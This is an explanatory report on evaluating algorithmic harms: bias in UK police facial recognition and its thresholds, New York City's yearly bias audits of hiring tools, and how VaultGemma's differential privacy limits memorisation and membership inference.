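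A high threshold causes more missed matches. At 0.90, nobody in the test appeared on a false list, but the algorithm missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 9.5% of white men and 1% of Asian men. NPL considers that a missed match has little effect on the person in the image, who stays unidentified. The people harmed are victims of crime and anyone the offender hurts later.

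### What the test left out

The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none came from a shop's security camera at night. NPL warns that image quality affects the scores, so the police may have to adjust the threshold for the images they use.

The test database was also about a hundredth of the size of the real one. If every photograph had the same independent chance of causing a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% among 180,000 photographs would become about 19% among 19 million. Real searches won't follow that calculation exactly, but a larger database certainly contains more lookalikes, including twins. One pair of twins took part in the test, and their photographs scored as high against each other as two photographs of the same person, so NPL left those comparisons out of the false positives.

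Police Scotland made 3,813 facial recognition searches in 2023–24, and only about 2% produced a positive match, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Many of the people in those images were presumably not in the database, so the figure does not measure the algorithm's accuracy. But it is a better guide to what a detective can expect from a search than the 99% laboratory figure.

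### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, responded to the findings in 2024 by ordering a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%, according to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. Forces complained that a tactic that used to work now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision.

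The council's figure has poor construct validity as a measure of useful leads because it counts any search that returns a face, even if every face is a stranger's. Its fall by three quarters therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the forces lost three quarters of their useful leads. On NPL's images, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false list but only 8% of the correct matches. If real searches behaved in the same way, about 41 of the 42 percentage points lost came from searches that had returned only the wrong people.

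The forces could fairly reply that their images are much worse than NPL's, and that a blurred picture of the right person may well score below a high threshold. The council could settle this only by counting how many candidates at each setting were the right person. It had a natural experiment that would have allowed this, but no such count seems to have been published.

Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, and NPL's final report was dated April 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of parliamentary business. The public learned of the findings only when the Home Office published the report on 4 December 2025, more than a year after ministers first heard of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, had found out only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical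 Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. However, the Home Office states that at the police's setting the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of NPL's searches, a rate it reached only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. In the year to March 2026, 74% of searches returned a possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article about a police inspection by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. At the stricter setting the figure was 14%, which suggests that forces have not gone back to it.

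### The police case and the critics' case

Police value the system mainly for its speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a study by South Wales Police in which identifying someone took about fourteen days without facial recognition and typically minutes with it. The same force used it to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of an attack on a woman he had followed off a bus, and he received a life sentence in 2021. A later edition of the factsheet describes a burglar who admitted to 79 break-ins after a search identified him. Cases like these show that the system can solve serious crimes, but nobody has said what scores these men's photographs received, so the cases don't show that a low threshold is necessary.

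The police also argue that a false candidate does no harm if a trained operator and an investigating officer both reject it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. On this view, a missed match is the worse error because it may leave a rapist free, while a false candidate takes an operator only a few minutes to check.

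Critics answer that arrests are not the only harm, and that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but said this was "more by luck than design". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked in Wilding and Boffey's article whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender biases.

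The claim that human checks remove the bias is still an assumption, because it depends on how good the operators are and NPL didn't test them. Their task is hard because the algorithm has picked the most similar faces out of 19 million, so a wrong candidate will often look very much like the suspect. The Home Office could test operators by giving them lists that don't include the right person and counting how often they confirm someone anyway.

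The police could also use more than one threshold. A force might accept 21 false lists for one more correct match when it is looking for a murderer, but it would be unlikely to do so when it is looking for a shoplifter. Using the lower threshold only for the most serious crimes would preserve most of the benefit that the police describe and keep many people from appearing on lists in searches over minor thefts.

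### The replacement algorithm

In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, a Cognitec spokeswoman says that NPL tested an old version of the product, 5.5, and that upgrades since then have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The current version is 5.9. This may be true, but the upgrades don't benefit people whose faces the police search with 5.5.

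The Home Office has chosen a different supplier, the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers. Idemia's algorithm uses a different scoring scale. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so with any threshold between the two, the algorithm made no mistakes for any group.

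A comparison of the two algorithms at settings with similar overall false positive rates is more revealing.

| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database whom it found | 99.0% | 100% |
| False positive rate, everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

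Idemia's algorithm is clearly better. The remaining differences between groups at this setting are small enough to be due to chance, although Black women still have the highest error rate.

The perfect score does not rule out false matches. If none of 60 Black women has one, the true rate for Black women could still be as high as 5%. The test was also too easy for this algorithm, because it used the same clear photographs and small database as before. On poor images, the scores for right and wrong people will probably overlap, and the police will again have to choose between more false matches and more missed matches. If Idemia's safe setting yields few leads in practice, forces will have the same reason as in 2024 to ask for a lower threshold.

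Police forces cannot yet use the new algorithm. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to try it out early in 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, the Home Office expects forces to be able to introduce it "from next year". Forces are presumably still using Cognitec's algorithm.

### NIST's results and other algorithms

Other algorithms show the same link between bias and the threshold. Computer Weekly reported that when NPL tested NEC's NeoFace for use with live cameras in 2023, differences between groups became statistically significant at the lower thresholds, with more false positives for Black people than for Asian or white people. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes a 2026 test in which the differences were not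 significant at thresholds of 55 and 63.

An algorithm that is worse at telling Black women apart gives pairs of different Black women higher similarity scores than pairs of different white men. If the threshold is above all of these scores, no group has any false matches, so the test shows no difference between groups. Lowering the threshold produces false matches among Black women first. A statement that an algorithm is unbiased is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

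NIST has tested far more algorithms than NPL has. In 2019 it examined 189 and found that when they compared one photograph with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. In searches of a whole database, Black women had the highest false positive rates, as in NPL's test of Cognitec. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the gaps are partly caused by the choice of training photographs.

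Better algorithms have not removed the differences between groups. The best-performing algorithm as of March 2025 had a false positive rate for women over 65 from West Africa that was 358 times its rate for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. CaraComp quotes this figure from the Federation of American Scientists, which draws on NIST's continuing tests.

That ratio is larger than the one for Cognitec's algorithm, but it compares the two most extreme of many narrow groups, while NPL's groups were much broader, so it doesn't mean that the newer algorithm is worse. A ratio also doesn't show how common the errors are. If the men's rate were one in ten million comparisons, the women's would be about one in 28,000, which matters little when a phone checks its owner's face but a great deal in a search of 19 million photographs. NIST's figure is a good reason to doubt that any supplier's algorithm,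 including Idemia's, is free of bias at every setting.

### The reviews of 2026 and the planned law

The ICO audited five police forces. One of them, Essex, had already paused its use of live facial recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The police chiefs had declined to pause use of the national database, but they would have given up more than a single force does by pausing.

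The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reported on all five audits in August. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted every one at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Among other things, the ICO wants forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better with data protection law when they used live cameras than when they searched stored photographs. Live cameras have attracted more protests and lawsuits, which may be why forces take more care with them.

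The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate had itself urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

The inspection covered a year in which police made 291,341 searches. CaraComp reports that inspectors found some officers relying too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches and had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The overreliance on matches undermines the argument that human checks make the bias harmless. The missing records also weaken the claim that nobody has come to harm, because someone who became a suspect through a false match may have no way to find out. Deleting the old photographs would help immediately,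 since people no longer in the database can't appear on a list.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office says the body could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. Police could use only systems that have passed rigorous independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a legal code of practice would set rules for all forces.

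Mandatory testing would have made little difference in 2024, because the police already had the results of a rigorous independent test. But they had no preset limit on how often the system could wrongly list people from any one group, and no outsider knew enough to object when they lowered the threshold. The November announcement doesn't set such a limit or require forces to publish their thresholds. The code of practice could do both, which would give the watchdog specific rules to enforce.

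## New York City's hiring-tool law: yearly bias audits by outside auditors

The UK government wants police to use only facial recognition systems that have passed an independent test for bias. New York City already requires a yearly independent bias test of hiring software and makes employers publish the results, but it doesn't require the software to pass.

### What the law requires

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT) to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

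Such a tool might rank CVs, score video interviews or rate answers to a questionnaire. To be covered by the law, it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase that the department's rules define narrowly. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds. An employer that gives equal weight to a tool's score, a CV and two interviews needs no audit, but it would need one if it raised the score's weight to 40%.

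The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the summary includes the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using a hiring tool and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process. The city's rules don't require employers to offer one, although DLA Piper calls the provision for requests a right to opt out.

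The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to notify a candidate. Using an unaudited tool for 30 days could therefore cost up to $44,000, and failing to notify 1,000 candidates could cost $500,000 or more.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

The auditor's task is mostly arithmetic. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) and the rules themselves use three metrics:

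- The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool selects, for example for an interview.
- The scoring rate is the share of a group's applicants who score above the median for all applicants. Auditors use it for tools that give scores.
- The impact ratio is a group's selection or scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

Auditors calculate these by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer whose tool selects 194 of them for interview.

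| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 102 | 20.4% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 92 | 18.4% | 0.90 |
| White | 800 | 160 | 20.0% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 34 | 17.0% | 0.85 |
| White men | 400 | 80 | 20.0% | 0.91 |
| White women | 400 | 80 | 20.0% | 0.91 |
| Black men | 100 | 22 | 22.0% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 12 | 12.0% | 0.55 |

The tool selects Black women barely half as often as Black men. The gaps by sex and by race look modest when measured separately because white women make up most of the women and Black men raise the average for Black applicants.

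Even so, the 0.55 is less certain than it looks. If the tool treated Black men and Black women alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The city's rules don't require auditors to calculate this probability or publish any measure of uncertainty.

The ratio can be almost meaningless for smaller groups. Suppose 25 Asian women also apply, and that over many applicants the tool would select 20% of them, the same as white men. There is about a one in ten chance that it selects two or fewer of the 25, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.36 or less. There is a similar chance that it selects eight or more. Asian women would then be the most-selected group, and the ratio for white men would fall from 0.91 to 0.63 or lower, even though the tool still selected 20% of white men.

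Dividing by the highest rate can also make a fair tool look unfair when groups are small. The federal categories that the city uses give 14 combinations of sex and race. If each group had 100 applicants and the employer selected a fifth of all applicants by lottery, the highest selection rate would typically be about 27%. A group selected at the true rate of 20% would then have an impact ratio of about 0.75. With 10,000 applicants in each group, that ratio would be about 0.97.

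The city lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's numbers and the auditor's reasons. But a ratio's reliability depends on how many people are in the group. An auditor could omit a group of 1,900 from a dataset of 100,000 applicants, though that is plenty for a reliable result, but would have to include a group of nine in a dataset of 300.

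Another problem with the scoring rate is that few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above it. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. The audit's arithmetic would be correct, but the audit would have poor construct validity as a measure of who gets an interview.

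### The four-fifths rule

American employers usually compare an impact ratio with 0.8. This "four-fifths rule" comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under them, agencies generally treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This was a rule of thumb, so agencies could disregard a low ratio based on very few people, or act on a higher one if the difference was statistically and practically significant. An employer could also defend a low ratio by showing that its selection method was related to the job.

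The result of the four-fifths rule depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. If a tool accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above four fifths, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

DCWP says its calculations are consistent with the section of the federal guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule, but it didn't set a pass mark, at 0.8 or any other ratio. An employer can therefore meet the audit requirement by publishing a ratio of 0.30, but it breaks the law if it uses an unaudited tool, even one that would have scored 1.00. In the terms used for NIST's framework, the city has specified the metric, the interval and the tester, but not the threshold or the action on failure.

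A bad audit result can still matter under other laws. In New York State, an employer can be liable for an AI system's discriminatory effect unless the tool is job related, serves a business necessity and has no less discriminatory substitute, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Federal enforcement is less certain. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June argued that enforcement based on disparate impact (unequal results for different groups, whether or not they were intended) contradicts Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work.

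### Equal selection or equal errors

An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. It doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, which was the basis of the UK police comparison. In the earlier benefits example, town and rural claims had different flagging rates despite equal error rates, and the same can happen in hiring. Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, that 500 in group A and 300 in group B would do the job well, and that the tool is equally accurate for both groups.

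| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected | 400 of 500 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 50 of 500 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 89% | 77% |

The impact ratio for group B is 0.69, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. The employer could fix that by lowering the cut-off for group B until the tool selected 450 people from each group, though using different cut-offs by race or sex is illegal under federal law. The 450 from group B might include 270 suitable applicants and 180 unsuitable ones. The tool would then select the two groups equally but with different error rates. It would miss 10% of suitable people in group B and 20% in group A, and would select 26% of unsuitable people in group B and 10% in group A.

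The reason is visible in the formula for the selection rate:

selection rate = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *p* is the share of the group who are suitable, *t* is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool selects, and *f* is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it selects. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the selection rates must differ too. The only exception is a tool for which *t* equals *f*, and such a tool is useless because it selects suitable and unsuitable people equally often.

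Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), about programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the same notation, with *v* for the share of selected people who are suitable,

*f* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v* × *t*

If *p* differs between two groups, an imperfect tool can't give both groups the same *f*, *t* and *v*. In the table, *f* and *t* are equal, so *v* has to differ (89% against 77%). An employer could truthfully call this tool fair because its error rates are equal, and a critic could just as truthfully call it unfair because a selected applicant from group B is less likely to succeed.

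An impact ratio of 0.69 therefore can't show whether a tool makes more mistakes about one group. A tool could also have a ratio of 1.00 without working, since selecting at random from enough applicants would produce the same ratio.

Those questions could be answered with error rates, but employers can rarely calculate them. The National Physical Laboratory knew who was in every photograph it used to test police software, whereas an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. For the people it hired, it may have only managers' ratings, and if the managers were biased, part of the apparent difference in suitability between the groups may come from that bias. The impact ratio avoids this problem because it doesn't measure suitability. That makes it a reasonable first check across thousands of employers, and a low ratio in a large sample is a good reason to examine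 what the tool scores highly.

### Who may audit, and with what data

The city sets three conditions for an auditor's independence, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer, the employment agency or the vendor that supplies the tool. The auditor must also have no direct or material indirect financial interest in any of them.

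These conditions exclude the vendor's own staff, but not an auditor who is lenient in order to be hired again the next year. Auditors also need no licence, whereas bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 must meet competence standards. One member of the public who commented on the proposed rules on the city's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* wanted the city to regulate the auditors as well.

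Vendors often commission one audit and give it to all their customers. The rules allow an employer to rely on an audit of other employers' pooled data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. A pooled result may not show how the tool performs at any one employer. If a tool favours men at a bank and women at a hospital chain, the combined impact ratio could be close to 1.

The rules leave much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out historical data from particular periods if the summary discloses this. An employer could therefore omit a quarter with poor results, and few applicants would read the disclosure.

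Researchers interviewed 16 people working in or around these audits, who said that auditors had difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor and how much an audit should cover. Some auditors only calculate the required ratios, while others want to examine the tool's design and the hiring process around it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) also lists restricted data as a common problem in auditing algorithms, along with uncertainty about which fairness metric to use.

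Some auditors have criticised the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on their work at Eticas.ai, a company that built software for these audits. They identify problems with the impact ratio, the reliability of the data and the groups the law covers. The required tests cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 or every wheelchair user could have perfect ratios.

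### How many employers have published audits?

There is no central register of the audits, so each count depends partly on how thoroughly people searched. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from only five companies in the first months of enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) says that by September 2024 a crowd-sourced list had reports from 25 companies, two of which had since taken theirs down. A more thorough search by researchers found 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024.

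In the most systematic check, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked at what 391 employers had posted and noted how easily a job seeker could find it. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

It would be wrong to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may:

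- use no automated tool for hiring;
- use one but give it no more weight than other criteria;
- have posted its audit where the students didn't find it;
- be breaking the law.

An outsider can't distinguish between these cases because the employer decides whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to tell anyone its decision. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that many employers exploit the definition by pointing to some human involvement. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the published counts how many do.

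The same discretion also skews the published results. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be partly because most hiring tools select groups at similar rates. But an employer that sees a ratio of 0.5 in a draft audit also has good reasons to drop the tool, or reduce its weight until the law no longer applies, without the public seeing that result. Published audits are therefore a poor sample for estimating how biased hiring tools are. If the law leads employers to abandon biased tools, counting audits won't measure that benefit.

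The counts would be far more informative if the city required every large employer to state whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, to publish its reasons. US federal agencies must publish such reasons for AI uses that are presumed high-impact.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded, in a report published on 2 December 2025, that it was "ineffective". The auditors interviewed officials, reviewed records, made test complaints and repeated some of the department's own checks.

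The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason may be that complaints made through 311, the city's hotline, often didn't reach the department. When the auditors called 311 to complain about a hiring tool, only three of their 12 calls got through to the department, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

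A better hotline would help only people who have something to report. Rejected applicants seldom know that a program screened them, and they are unlikely to find out if the employer has posted neither a notice nor an audit. A low number of complaints is therefore as hard to interpret as a low number of appeals at the benefits agency.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DLA Piper notes that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

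Those 17 potential violations are unproven, and they don't give a rate for employers in general because the department picked the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. Such a review can find defective audits but not missing ones, and employers that publish nothing may well comply less often.

In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also said that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue to put education first (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

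Timko and Schmidt report that the agency enforcing the law accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers repeat their audits every year and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to investigate why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Without that work, the agency can't know whether its belief about compliance is right.

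### Employers, advocates and the changes of 2026

Publishing audit results on a company's website carries a legal risk, because a low ratio may attract the attention of a rejected applicant's lawyer even if chance or a real difference in qualifications explains it. Lawyers who advise employers nevertheless warn them not to rely on weak enforcement. DLA Piper tells clients not to assume that a vendor's audit meets the law, and suggests having outside counsel review existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential. Jennie Cunningham and Amanda Witt recommend testing tools for discriminatory effects even where no law requires it, in the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

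Advocates complain that the law expects too much of applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Someone who does find an audit learns the tool's average results for large groups, which won't explain why they were rejected. Audits would probably do more good if a regulator read all of them and followed up on the low ratios.

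The department now has more capacity to do that. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their hiring tools now. In an autumn speech, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The department will have to divide its attention between hiring tools and personalised prices, hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions.

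The audit requirement has stayed the same. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but doesn't amend Local Law 144. In May, council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. The office would recommend penalties but couldn't impose them.

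Other states have adopted notice requirements more readily than audits. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since 1 January 2026 and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires no bias audit. Cunningham and Witt explain that Connecticut's courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers there a reason to test even though they won't have to publish a ratio.

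## VaultGemma: measuring how much a language model reveals about its training data

A language model can harm people who have never used it. Developers train these models on trillions of words from websites and other sources, some of which include names, addresses and medical histories. A stranger may later be able to get this information out of the model.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy, a technique that puts a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one piece of its training text. Google published the limit, along with a test in which the model leaked nothing. Researchers at the University of Illinois then ran a harder test and got a different result.

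### Memorisation and membership inference

A model has memorised a text from its training data if it can reproduce the text exactly or almost exactly. Testers usually give the model the beginning of a training document and check whether its continuation matches the original.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. A model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it wasn't, so the attacker can measure the probability of the record and guess that it was in the training data if the result is above some threshold. A correct guess can expose private information. For example, if a clinic trained a model on letters to its HIV patients, anyone who could show that a person's letter was in the training data would learn that person's diagnosis.

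Large language models are difficult targets for this attack. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, which NIST's catalogue of metrics cites, Michael Duan and colleagues found that most attacks barely beat guessing. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried a stronger attack that involved training many comparison models on different selections of text. It beat guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, but its own AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. One likely reason is that most texts are used only a few times in training, among billions of others.

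An attack with a low average success rate can still identify a few people with near certainty, so testers should also report the true positive rate (the share of training records that the attack correctly calls "in") at a very low false positive rate. The training records also need to be comparable to the other records in the test. If all the training texts date from before 2024 and all the others are newer, an attack can score well just by telling old text from new, and the test has poor construct validity.

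### Why k-anonymity suits tables better

The k-anonymity metric in NIST's Playbook depends on how many people in a table share the same identifying details, so an analyst must first decide which columns could identify someone.

Protecting people's privacy is hard even when the data is in tables. The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) describes how Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a medical database without names in 1997 by matching sex, birth date and postcode against the voter register. She later found that these three details single out 87% of Americans.

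Ordinary text has no columns. A blog post may identify its author by mentioning that she is the only vet in her village, and no analyst could list every such clue in trillions of words. Also, k-anonymity describes only the data, and two models trained on the same text could leak very different amounts of it.

Differential privacy avoids both problems. It treats all information as potentially identifying, and it applies to the training procedure itself.

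### The definition

Differential privacy compares what could happen if a piece of data is in the training set with what could happen if it isn't. *Evaluation of Open-Source Tools for Differential Privacy* gives the usual inequality:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

- *M* is the training procedure, which includes some random choices.
- *D* and *D′* are two training sets that differ in one unit of data, such as one document or one person's records.
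- *S* is any set of possible results, for example all the models that would correctly complete Maria's home address.
- Pr is the probability of getting a result in that set.
- ε (epsilon) limits how much one unit can change that probability. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for rare cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of training sets, in either order, and for every set of results. Suppose a model trained without the one document that mentions Maria's address would have a one in a million chance of completing the address correctly. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, adding the document can multiply that chance by at most e², raising it to about 7.4 in a million.

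The inequality also limits membership inference. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a document was in the training data can become at most 88% sure after studying the model. With an ε of 1 the limit is 73%, and with an ε of 10 it is above 99.99%.

Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. If a model learns from thousands of documents that workers at a certain factory often develop lung disease, a user can guess that a particular worker is at risk, even if no document mentions that worker.

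### Clipping and noise

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, describe how Google trained the model. They cut the training text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so each sequence is about 750 words long. The 13 trillion tokens make roughly 12.7 billion sequences. The training program then repeated these steps 100,000 times:

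1. It picked a random batch of about 518,000 sequences.
2. For each sequence, it calculated the adjustment to the model's internal numbers that would make the model better at predicting that sequence.
3. It shrank every adjustment larger than a fixed limit down to that limit. This is clipping.
4. It added up the adjustments, added random noise, and changed the model accordingly.

Without clipping, a sequence with unusual content, such as a list of phone numbers, might change the model a lot. Clipping limits how much each sequence can change the model, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the sequence had any effect. The model can still learn patterns that many sequences share, such as grammar, because the adjustments from those sequences add up while the noise stays the same size.

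The standard deviation of the noise was about 0.61 times the clipping limit. That much noise would hide a single sequence poorly from an attacker who knew which batch it was in. But each sequence had about a one in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch, and the attacker doesn't know which batches included it. Privacy-accounting software combined the possible loss from all 100,000 steps into one ε and one δ.

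### Google's results

For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit is one sequence.

Google also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training data samples and comparing the next 50 tokens it generated with those in the sample. A continuation counted as exactly memorised if every token matched and as approximately memorised if it differed by no more than 10%. Google found no memorisation of either kind.

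A result of zero in a million means the true rate for samples picked this way is probably below three in a million. The result is more convincing because every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had detectable memorisation in the same kind of test. Newer models had lower rates, but VaultGemma had a lower rate than all of them even though it used the older Gemma 2 recipe.

### One person in many sequences

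The guarantee protects a single sequence, but one person's data may appear in many. If someone's address is in two sequences and one is removed, the model can still learn the address from the other. The ε for a group of *k* sequences is *k* times the ε for one, and δ grows too. The table shows what this means for an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1%.

| Sequences with the person's data | ε for that person | Highest possible true positive rate |
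|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 7 | 14 | Above 99.99% |

These are worst-case limits, and with the type of noise Google used, real attacks would probably be much less successful. But once a person's data is in three sequences, the published guarantee puts almost no limit on how successful an attack could be.

A single web page can end up in several sequences. Google split long documents across sequences and sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

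Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. Users want the model to provide the capital of France, but not a home address that forty people-search websites have copied.

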